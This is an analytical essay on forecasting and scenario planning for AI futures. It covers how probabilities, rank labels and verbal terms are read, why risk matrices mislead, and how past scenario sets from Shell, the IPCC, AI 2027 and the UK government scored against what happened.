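The Forecasting Research Institute's posts on three surveys from April to July 2026 give no new split between the scenarios. In the first, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Their median forecast for the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The 2025 split may therefore give slow progress too much weight.

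The next two surveys asked for forecasts conditional on each scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 1.65 million after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. A minister who distrusts any probability assigned to rapid progress can still use such forecasts to see which problems depend on the speed of AI progress.

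Better probabilities for the scenarios might not resolve much of the uncertainty about jobs. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. So two economists could agree on every scenario's probability and still give the ministry opposite advice about clerks.

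An average also hides how far apart the experts are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in all the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it, either. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde illustrate this with an older example of three tennis matches. Miss Julie knows both players in the first match and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet many people would bet only on the first.

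### Letting the decision settle it

The team should first work out what probability would change the decision. The ministry has two decisions to make in 2027 (all figures are illustrative). An option on the land for the second ten centres costs €6 million and saves €30 million if the country needs them, so it is worth buying if the probability of needing them is above 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. Signing for all twenty centres now, instead of building ten and holding the land, saves €20 million if the country needs the second ten and wastes €60 million if it doesn't. Signing now is therefore worthwhile only if the probability is above 60 ÷ (20 + 60), or 75%.

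To estimate the probability, an official assigns every outcome to the closest scenario and multiplies two numbers for each.

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Probability of needing the second ten in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Regulated growth | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Present course | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.280 |
| Unregulated acceleration | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

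The products sum to 0.675, or about 68%. A colleague who gives Stall 40%, Regulated growth 20%, Present course 30% and Unregulated acceleration 10% gets 44%. Another, who gives the same scenarios 5%, 10%, 35% and 50%, gets 76%. All three would buy the land, but they disagree about the contract for twenty centres.

The choice between the three positions can follow from this:

- Leave the scenarios unranked if the same plan is best for every probability that anyone involved seriously holds. A ranking would add an argument without changing the plan. This also suits workshops whose purpose is to make people consider futures they would rather ignore.
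- Rank them in words or by potential surprise if people must decide which scenario to work on first, and the evidence supports an order but not a number. Each label needs a date and a reason.
- Give probabilities if money spent on one scenario is no longer available for another, or if people's estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Attach the probability to the question that decides the matter, and publish the range of estimates and the evidence behind them.

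The ministry therefore buys the land without waiting for its officials to agree on a ranking. For the contract, it publishes a probability of 44–76% that the country will need the second ten centres, and builds only ten because nearly all of that range is below 75%. Its regional offices can prepare courses for only one scenario at a time, so it briefs them on the four scenarios in order, with Present course first and Stall last.

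## What an ordinal label can and cannot say

The ministry has told its regional offices the order of its four scenarios, from most to least likely: Present course, Unregulated acceleration, Regulated growth, Stall. A manager who draws up a budget from that list will want to know how likely Unregulated acceleration is, but the order only limits its probability to between 0% and 50%.

### The limits that follow from an order

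Suppose the scenarios exclude one another, so that their probabilities sum to at most 1. Write p₁ for the probability of the scenario in first place, p₂ for the one in second place, and so on. Each of the first k scenarios is at least as probable as the one in place k, so

k × pₖ ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ 1, and therefore pₖ ≤ 1/k.

Second place can't exceed 50%, because first place needs at least as much. If the scenarios also cover every possible future, their probabilities sum to exactly 1. The largest of n numbers can't be smaller than their average, so p₁ is at least 1/n. Four scenarios that meet both conditions have these limits:

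| Place | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 100% |
| Second | 0% | 50% |
| Third | 0% | 33% |
| Fourth | 0% | 25% |

An ordinal label only ranks a scenario against the others, so "most plausible" doesn't mean "more likely than not". Kokotajlo and his co-authors, for example, considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence but thought it would probably come later.

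The ministry's scenarios exclude one another, because its thresholds put every outcome into exactly one combination. But they cover only 4 of the 24 combinations. If each of the other 20 had a probability of 2%, together they would have 40%, and the minimum probability of the top-ranked scenario would drop from 25% to 15%. The British government's five futures overlap. Five descriptions that can all be true at once can each have a probability of 90%, so ranking them sets no limits on their probabilities.

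### Turning ranks into percentages

A manager who needs numbers can still calculate some. One convention treats every set of probabilities that fits the order as equally good and takes the average of them all. For four exhaustive scenarios, the sets that fit lie between four extremes:

- 100, 0, 0, 0
- 50, 50, 0, 0
- 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓, 0
- 25, 25, 25, 25.

The average of the four extremes is also the average of everything between them. It comes to about 52, 27, 15 and 6%.

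These figures are based only on the order of the scenarios, and other conventions produce different ones. Giving the scenarios 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and dividing by ten produces 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Weights of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, scaled to total 100%, produce 48, 24, 16 and 12%. The scenario in last place, Stall, therefore has a probability of 6, 10 or 12% depending on the convention, and no fact about AI or investment helps to choose between them. This is false precision, because the percentages look like the results of a study but contain no more information than the ranking.

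The averaging convention can also raise a scenario's probability when a less plausible one is added to the list. Suppose the ministry adds a fifth scenario, a government takeover of the AI companies, and ranks it last. The same calculation now gives 46, 26, 16, 9 and 4%, so Stall rises from 6% to 9%. Adding a scenario should lower Stall's probability if it changes it at all.

### One order, two decisions

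The made-up percentages matter once money depends on them. Suppose the ministry could pay €10 million now for a reserve of trainers. In Unregulated acceleration, the reserve would save €80 million in emergency contracts, and in the other three scenarios it would save nothing. The figures are illustrative. Two officials agree on the order of the scenarios but have different probabilities in mind:

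| | Present course | Unregulated acceleration | Regulated growth | Stall | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | €24 million |
| Second official | 85% | 10% | 4% | 1% | €8 million |

The first official should buy the reserve, because the average saving of €24 million is more than it costs, but the second should not. The break-even probability is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%, and a scenario ranked second can be more or less likely than that. If the ministry used the averaging convention's 27%, it would buy the reserve, but only because of a rule for filling in missing information.

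A ranking is enough to settle some decisions. If the ministry could afford only one of two precautions that cost the same and would save the same amount in different scenarios, it should choose the one for the higher-ranked scenario. The upper limit on each rank's probability can also settle a decision. A precaution that costs €30 million and saves €80 million in Stall is worth buying only if Stall has a probability above 37.5%. Stall is ranked fourth, so its probability can't exceed 25%, and the officials can reject the precaution without agreeing on an exact figure.

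### A story or a class of futures

All these calculations assume everyone knows what the label applies to. In the ministry's path to Regulated growth, AI agents cut off payments at several banks, investigators trace the failure to a very large model, a member of Congress introduces a permit bill, both houses pass it, the President signs it, and an agency is ready to grant permits by the end of 2030. If each of these six steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

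Even that figure is too high, because the path puts the bank failure in January 2029, and nobody would give a failure in that particular month a 70% chance. If the chance is 5%, the probability of the whole path drops to less than 1%. Yet the country could get the same AI, investment and permit law without a bank failure, after a spying scandal or a change of mind in Congress. In an earlier illustration, an official gave 20% to the whole class of outcomes closer to Regulated growth than to any other scenario.

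The ranking of two scenarios can even reverse depending on which reading is used. The same official gave the class around Stall 10%. If the writer tells the Stall story with no dates and only two events, that story might have a probability of 5%. The Stall story would then be more likely than the Regulated growth story, even though the class around Stall is only half as likely as the class around Regulated growth.

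### How readers understand probability words

Most scenario sets use words instead of ranks, and people disagree widely about what the words mean. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped found the office that wrote such estimates, recalls that a State Department planner later asked him what odds this meant. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planner had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and found that their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

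Ten years later, a vague phrase may have helped cause a military disaster when the United States carried out its plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote this expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

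In a CIA table, the agency's analysts most often took "serious possibility" to mean a 60% chance, and the policy officers who read their reports most often took it to mean 70%. Only about half of each group came within ten points of that group's most common answer.

The IPCC tried to solve the problem by defining its terms in a table. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested the table on 223 volunteers from a university community. Each person read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. One group had no definitions, a second could open the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a range of numbers next to the term in every sentence. The median answers were:

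| Term | IPCC's definition | Without numbers in the sentence | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Being able to open the table with a click helped only a little. Only 6% of the people who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%.

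Without numbers in the sentences, 64% of people also put at least two of the terms in the wrong order, for example by giving a "very unlikely" event a higher probability than an "unlikely" one. With numbers, 50% still did. This is a serious problem for ordinal labels, because they convey only order. But the wording of the sentences probably caused some of the mistakes. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four sentences to get enough examples of the low terms, and several contained a double negative, such as a statement that storms were "unlikely" to "not become more intense". *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. Readers who see four scenarios numbered from 1 to 4 on one page should make fewer such mistakes, although none of these experiments tested that.

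Budescu later repeated the test with other researchers in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where he worked, most of the more than 11,000 participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item about the study, reports that 27% of people understood the terms as the IPCC intended. Showing people the numerical ranges as well raised this to 40%, but most still kept to their own sense of the word.

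Research since 2020 has found similar results. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found 24 studies in which people had put numbers on a total of 145 medical probability terms. On average, "very likely" meant 84% and "rare" meant 10%, but the numbers varied widely between people and between studies. In an experiment reported in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 1,202 people read a fictional intelligence assessment that used NATO's probability terms. Those who saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, agreed with the official meanings significantly better than those who saw only words.

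Words also influence readers in ways that numbers don't. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research showing that phrases such as "it is possible" direct attention to reasons why something might happen, and phrases such as "it is doubtful" to reasons why it might not. People may therefore prepare less for Stall if an official calls it "doubtful" than if the official calls it "possible", even if both words mean 10%.

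When teams use language models to draft or summarise scenarios, the models' interpretation of the labels matters too. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that 7 of 10 models matched the most common human reading of uncertainty phrases better than individual people did on average. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions. The models varied most on "possible", which people also interpret inconsistently. A few models translated words into numbers and back no more consistently than chance. A model that rewrites "less plausible" as "possible" could change the meaning for every later reader, so someone should check the labels in a summary against the originals.

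### Multiplying ranks and scores

Some teams score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for damage, multiply the two, and prepare first for the scenario with the highest product. This is a form of risk matrix, a table that converts ratings of frequency and severity into priorities. Organisations use such matrices in many areas, including terrorism and construction projects. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

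For example, a team might divide probability into five bands of 20 percentage points and losses into five bands of €20 million.

| | Probability | Loss | Scores | Product | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 21% | €81 million | 2 and 5 | 10 | €17 million |
| Risk Y | 59% | €59 million | 3 and 3 | 9 | €35 million |

X is just above the bottom of both its bands and Y is just below the top of both of its bands, so the scores overstate X and understate Y. The team would work on X first, although Y costs twice as much on average.

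Cox also showed that when more severe risks are less frequent, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose a team rates a probability as high if it is at least 50% and a loss as high if it is at least €50 million. For every risk on its list, the probability in percent and the loss in millions of euros add up to 75. A 40% chance of losing €35 million (an average loss of €14 million) is low on both scales, so the team rates it "low". A 65% chance of losing €10 million (an average loss of €6.5 million) is high on one scale, so it is rated "medium". Every "medium" risk on this list has a smaller average loss than every "low" one, so the team would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

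Scenario sets are exposed to this problem because people often rank the most damaging futures as least plausible, so a team should not multiply plausibility ranks by damage scores. The ministry's cross-impact table also adds ordinal scores, which treats a 2 as twice as strong as a 1. Increasing the magnitude of only the strong scores can change which combinations pass.

People like risk matrices for their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and their reputation as the best tool when there is little data, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). Better design can help. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studied how to communicate risk, presents a version in its leaflet *The Risk Matrix* with cells that grow larger as the risk increases. The British government adopted this shape for its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who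 used this version correctly answered 11 of 18 questions about which risk was worse, but seven wrong answers is still a lot for a tool meant for comparing risks.

### What coarse labels cost

A team that uses only vague labels to avoid false precision can waste information. Friedman and colleagues measured how much, using 888,328 forecasts of political events that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

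They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and calculated how much worse the scores became. With three bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

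| Forecasters | Seven official intelligence terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| The best 2% ("superforecasters") | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The percentage losses for the best forecasters are huge partly because their scores were already close to zero, which makes a small absolute loss a large relative one. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three bands, raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times as high. A few such questions raise the average loss a great deal, and the median loss with three bands was 55%. Still, the best forecasters lost accuracy across the whole scale, including the middle.

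This is strong evidence that political forecasts can sometimes support finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely". It is weaker evidence about AI in 2030, because people made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and every question had an outcome a judge could check. The ministry should therefore ask for a number when it wants to know whether Congress will pass a permit bill within the next few months. For a whole scenario several years away, nobody has shown that the difference between 17% and 19% is meaningful.

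Limiting forecasts to seven defined terms reduces the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%, so a short list of well-defined labels is a reasonable compromise. A rank alone can be even vaguer than a choice between two probability bands. Each band is 50 percentage points wide, whereas the top-ranked of four exhaustive scenarios can have any probability from 25% to 100%.

### Repairing the ministry's labels

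The ministry first decides that a label applies to the exact combination of states at the end of 2030, not to the story. "Regulated growth" would then count as having happened even if no bank ever lost its payments. The other 20 combinations go into a fifth category, "none of these".

Before anyone rates anything, it defines three labels. "More plausible" means a probability of at least 25%, "less plausible" means at least 10% but under 25%, and "least plausible" means under 10%. Five officials then write down their probabilities separately, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. The figures are illustrative.

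| Official | Present course | Unregulated acceleration | Regulated growth | Stall | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 45% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 15% | 8% | 27% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 35% |

The numbers are lower than in the ministry's earlier estimates, which assigned every possible outcome to one of the four scenarios. All five officials rank Present course as the most likely of the four and Stall as the least likely. But three of them think "none of these" is more likely than Present course, which a ranking of only the four scenarios would not have shown.

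The officials can't agree on second place. Three put Unregulated acceleration above Regulated growth, two put it below, and both scenarios have estimates from 10% to 20%. The order that the ministry sent to its regional offices therefore contained a distinction that its own raters don't support. The ministry merges the two places and prints the range of estimates beside each label wherever it appears, since Budescu and colleagues found that readers understand a term better with numbers next to it:

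- Present course: more plausible (25–35%)
- Unregulated acceleration and Regulated growth: less plausible (10–20% each)
- Stall: least plausible (5–8%)
- None of these: 27–45%.

Kent went through a similar process with a colleague. They began with 11 phrases and tried to attach odds to each, but found that the evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions. They cut the list to five grades, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Some of Kent's colleagues objected that artificial definitions gave language a "bogus precision". They were right that a definition adds no evidence, but it does let the reader know what the writer meant, which Kent's own board had failed to make clear.

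Official lists of definitions differ, so copying one isn't safe. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared lists from American and British intelligence and found that they defined every phrase differently. "Likely" had an upper limit of 80% in the American list and 70% in the British one. The British list also had gaps, so an analyst using it had no word for an 87% chance.

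Ho and colleagues based their definitions on how people use the words. In one version, they asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each phrase. They set the boundary between two phrases at the point where the second began to fit better than the first. Using a similar method on climate terms, they got a band of 75–100% for "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%. Even with the IPCC's table in front of them, British and Australian readers who estimated what its sentences meant gave answers within the IPCC's bands only about a quarter of the time. Between 40% and 50% of their answers fell within the new bands. Part of the gain arises because some of the new bands are wider, which makes them easier to hit but less informative. The ministry could run the same test on a few dozen regional staff before it prints its labels.

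A team that won't give probabilities can instead define its labels by evidence, such as Wiek's plausibility indications. For example, "precedented" could mean that something comparable has happened before, and "under way" that the first event specific to the path has already occurred. In 2027, the ministry could call Regulated growth precedented, but not Unregulated acceleration. These labels describe what officials know, so they shouldn't appear in an order that readers could mistake for a ranking by likelihood. Kent similarly reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned versions such as "serious possibility" and "just possible".

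The officials still can't decide from the new labels whether to buy the €10 million reserve of trainers, because the break-even point of 12.5% lies inside the range for Unregulated acceleration. But they can now see that they asked about the wrong event. The ministry would need the extra trainers whenever AI beats top experts and most employees use it, whatever happens to investment or to American law. Four combinations meet those conditions, including Unregulated acceleration. If every official gives the other three a combined probability of 5%, the estimates rise from 10–20% to 15–25%. All of them are then above the break-even point, so the ministry buys the reserve.

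## Scoring scenarios against what happened

In January 2031 the ministry will know how AI turned out, and someone should then check how good its scenarios were by asking six questions. Asking only whether one scenario came true is a poor test, because a set can pass by luck or by covering nearly every outcome.

In one invented ending to the example, AI beats top experts in 93 of the 100 test projects in December 2030. Investment has expanded, a permit law is in force and most employees use AI on most working days (A3 B2 C2 D2). The ministry's scorecard would look like this:

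| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Did the outcome match a scenario? | No, the ministry had dropped this combination |
| Width | How much of what could have happened did the set include? | 4 of 24 combinations |
| Closest scenario | Which scenario has the fewest wrong drivers? | Regulated growth and Unregulated acceleration, with one each |
| Triggers | Did the right ones occur, on time and in order? | Yes: the vote in December 2029, then the AI test in June 2030 |
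| Ranking | Do higher-ranked scenarios happen more often? | One set can't show this |
| Simple rule | How would "everything stays as it was in 2027" have done? | Wrong on three drivers |

The scenario set fails on coverage but does well on triggers, and it beats the simple rule. The gap in coverage did little harm, because clerks faced much the same AI as in the scenario "Unregulated acceleration".

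### Why a set that contains everything earns no credit

If the ministry had written up all 24 combinations, one of them would have been right whatever happened. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have done the same, so the match would be no evidence of skill.

For a range of numbers, forecasters can use a rule called the interval score, in which lower is better:

score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome missed it

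Here α is the chance, stated in advance, that the outcome will fall outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so every point of distance adds 10. Suppose two teams forecast the share of employees who will use AI on most working days, and both call their range an 80% range:

| Range | Score if the outcome is 55% | If it is 66% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 80 | 120 |
| 0–100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

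The second team can't miss, but it always scores 100. The first team does worse than that only when the outcome falls more than eight points outside its range. Most scenario sets don't include an α, so a scorer can report their coverage and width but can't tell how heavily to penalize a miss.

Judging a set of scenarios by whichever one came closest also makes the set look more accurate than it is. If every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100 is equally likely, a single guess at 50 will be off by 25 points on average. With four evenly spaced guesses, at 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, the nearest will be off by only 6.25 points on average. The four guesses look four times as accurate, although they reflect no knowledge of the future. A fair comparison gives the rival method the same number of guesses.

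### Shell and the oil crisis of 1973

According to Harvard Business Review, Shell's planners had envisioned the crises of the 1970s "to some extent". In the more famous version of the story, they foresaw the oil crisis and the company was ready for it. Much of the story comes from people with a stake in it. Shell (2013), for example, introduced its own book on 40 years of scenarios as a "celebration".

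Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) draws on Pierre Wack's papers and British government records. In June 1971 Wack showed Shell's executives three futures: steady growth in oil demand, a crisis in which producing countries raised taxes and asserted control, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. In September 1972 he warned of a "major discontinuity" in the oil market, which he expected around a meeting that OPEC, the producers' cartel, had planned for 1975. The embargo began in October 1973, so the planners had named the right kind of event but expected it two years too late.

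Shell's scenarios did worse on the price. The figures come from Michael Jefferson, a former Shell economist, who reviewed the company's scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022).

| Source | Oil price per barrel |
|---|---|
| Shell study, January 1971 | No more than $2.75 by 1975 |
| Highest scenario, January 1973 | $6.15 |
| Jefferson's own guess for the years after 1976 | $10–12 |

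Oil prices quadrupled in the crisis, and Jefferson says the rise was in line with what he had expected. If so, the price ended far above every scenario in the 1973 set, including one named "Energy Crisis". The set still came closer than the study from two years earlier, which had not allowed for a break in the trend. It would be harder to show that Shell's planners did better than their competitors because, as Turnbull notes, other oil companies were also warning governments about shortages.

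It is less clear whether the scenarios changed Shell's strategy. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they did, while Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that they did. The planners certainly used the scenarios to lobby governments. In October 1973 they toured oil-importing countries to argue for saving energy. Turnbull thinks Shell's motive was partly to discourage nationalisation.

Shell made one large investment that seems to have followed from a scenario, and it went badly. Jefferson links Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor company, to a 1971 scenario in which coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of energy. By 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share. Jimmy Davidson, who had run the planning department, recalled that his colleagues' work led directly to the investments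 in coal and nuclear power.

Jefferson also disputes Wack's reputation for foresight. He says Wack and Edward Newland were incurable optimists who took seriously a 1974 scenario called "A New Belle Epoque" and paid too little attention to the risk of another Middle Eastern crisis. In March 1976, Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall. Only one colleague on the team agreed, although the June 1978 scenario book did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. The Shah left Iran in January 1979, and oil prices rose sharply again.

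A later scenario did better. In November 1979 Shell's European office, where Jefferson then worked, issued "Hard Times", in which the oil price rose steeply, fell and then partly recovered. Jefferson says prices followed this pattern over the next seven years, and that he used the scenario in 1981 to talk refinery planners out of an expansion.

Jefferson's account supports a modest version of the story, in which the scenarios prepared people for a type of crisis and sometimes stopped a bad investment. But he joined Shell in January 1974, after the embargo had begun, and calls the account his personal memories. His own forecasts also look better in it than anyone else's.

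### Emissions scenarios and measured emissions

The IPCC's emissions scenarios are easier to score because they contain numbers and the measured figures are public. Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006), in *The consistency of IPCC's SRES scenarios to recent literature and recent projections*, compared the forty scenarios published in 2000 with data for 1990–2000. They found fairly small inconsistencies and saw no immediate need for a large-scale update. The test was easy because the scenario writers worked from 1996 to 1999, when most of the decade was already over.

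In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions were growing faster than in most of the scenarios that relied heavily on fossil fuels. Growth slowed again after 2012. A scorer would have called the scenarios too low after looking only at the fast years, but might have called them too high after looking only at the slow ones.

In *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021) compared four generations of scenarios with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, which grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018.

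| Scenario set | Years it covered by 2018 | Measured emissions |
|---|---|---|
| SA90 (1990) | 33 | Above the range after 2000 |
| IS92 (1992) | 28 | Inside the range |
| SRES (2000) | About 20 | Inside the range |
| SSP baselines (2010s) | About 15 | Inside the range, recently near its low end |

SA90 was the only set of scenarios whose range didn't include the actual growth in emissions. Its highest scenario had emissions growing by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, while Pedersen and colleagues put the actual rate at 1.8%. The other three scenarios were all lower, and two of them assumed new climate policies. Later sets added scenarios with high emissions.

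A simple trend would have done worse, at least if it had been based on a long period. According to Pedersen and colleagues, emissions grew by about 1,800% between 1900 and 2018. Excluding the slower growth since 1990 leaves about 2.8% a year for the first 90 years. Continuing that rate from roughly 6 billion tonnes of carbon in 1990 gives 13 billion in 2018, but measured emissions were just under 10 billion. The middle scenarios came much closer. A trend based on a shorter period of slower growth might have matched them.

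The totals were good, but they included errors that cancelled out. The IS92 and SRES scenarios underestimated emissions growth outside the OECD countries, while emissions in the OECD countries were at the bottom of the IS92 range and below the SRES range. The IS92 scenarios also projected that non-fossil energy would grow by 2.8–4.9% a year, but it grew by 1.7%. A climate modeller who needed only the world total could rely on these scenarios more safely than a company deciding where to build wind farms.

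Some of the success also comes from hindsight. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) says that researchers finalised the SSP scenarios in 2015–17 with historical data up to 2015. Most of the years in which emissions stayed inside the SSP range had therefore already happened by then. Two of the scorers had also helped to build the scenarios they scored. Detlef van Vuuren worked on the newest scenarios and Rob Swart on the SRES set. Anyone can repeat the comparison from public data, so their involvement matters less than it does for Shell.

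These results provide little evidence about 2100. Across the four generations, the scenarios put that year's emissions at between about 3 and 35 billion tonnes of carbon. The scenarios had not diverged much by 2018, and some that rise at first fall steeply later. Seven new scenarios have replaced the SSP set for climate modelling, but their emissions data came out on 1 September 2026, so it is too early to score them.

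### AI 2027 after its first year

*AI 2027*, the dated story with one branching point, includes numerical predictions for 2025. Its makers, the AI Futures Project, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that the quantitative measures advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a range of 58–66% for different ways of averaging over categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The graders consider this a worse indicator, and they may be right, since equal weighting lets several predictions about one subject outweigh a single prediction about another. But a reader who preferred the median could say that the scenario was only slightly too fast.

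The average was pulled down by the grade for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, which the graders had to estimate. They had written the story before METR published a trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. AI Futures Project says that its estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of the year. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the low grade mostly reflected this revision to the starting level. The same grader said that AI companies' revenue had been higher than the story predicted.

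The graders then applied the slower pace to the rest of the story, which appeared in April 2025. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, the same events would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which would delay the events further unless AI itself speeds up the research.

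Kokotajlo and his co-authors deserve credit for publishing numbers that could turn out wrong and for reporting an unfavorable result. But they also chose the measures, estimated those that nobody can observe directly, and decided how to average them, so an outside grader using the same predictions might get a different figure.

The grade also includes no comparison with a simple rule, such as extending each trend from before April 2025. A pace of 65% shows that the story was too fast, but the simple rule might have been further off in either direction. The 65% figure also isn't evidence against the makers' own median estimates, which were later than the story.

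### How the British scenarios of 2023 have aged

The five AI scenarios that the British government's analysts built in 2023 also end in 2030, so nobody can fully score them until then. But some scenarios can be ruled out earlier, because AI capability rarely goes backwards. Once the best systems have passed the capability level in a scenario, that scenario can't come true. Some other drivers can reverse, as when countries that have quarrelled sign an agreement, so those can't be scored until the end.

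"AI Disappoints", the scenario with the least AI progress in the 2023 set, is the most at risk of being proved wrong. In it, capability improves only somewhat by 2030, but by February 2026 AI systems could already complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. Even the slowest path in the 2026 set goes further, so the Government Office for Science evidently no longer thought a halt was worth a scenario. But "somewhat" is vague, and a reader who expected more from AI in 2023 could argue that the scenario is still possible.

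The rest of the revision provides little evidence about the old scenarios' accuracy. For example, the separate score for labour displacement came from reviewers' comments, not from events. The same office also wrote the new scenarios, so they can't be used to check the old ones.

The office made the ageing worse by releasing the set after more than a quarter of its period, 2023 to 2030, had passed. Now that a newer set exists, people may forget to score the old one. The office should score both at the end of 2030, using the texts as it first published them. Otherwise a scenario maker can avoid every bad result by revising its scenarios before they are scored.

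### Polyscene's test from January 2021

The program Polyscene searches for outcomes within a limited number of events. Its makers can test it by giving it the facts of a past date and comparing its scenarios with what followed, which a workshop can't do. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose 1 January 2021 and checked events up to 1 January 2026.

The first Polyscene model covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. With a limit of five events, the scenarios put five pairs at war. Three of those wars happened: Russia and Ukraine from February 2022, Iran and Israel in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and the United States in June 2025. The other two, Iran against Ukraine and Russia against the United States, were false alarms. The scenarios left the remaining ten pairs at peace, and none of them fought.

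Polyscene's result is better than chance. There are 3,003 ways to choose five pairs out of 15, and 66 of them include all three wars, so a random choice would do as well about 2% of the time. It is harder to beat a simple rule that lists every pair the model's starting data already described as hostile or tense. There were three hostile pairs and four tense ones, and those seven included all three wars, so the rule would have had four false alarms instead of two. Polyscene improved on it by leaving out two pairs, Russia and Israel, and China and the United States.

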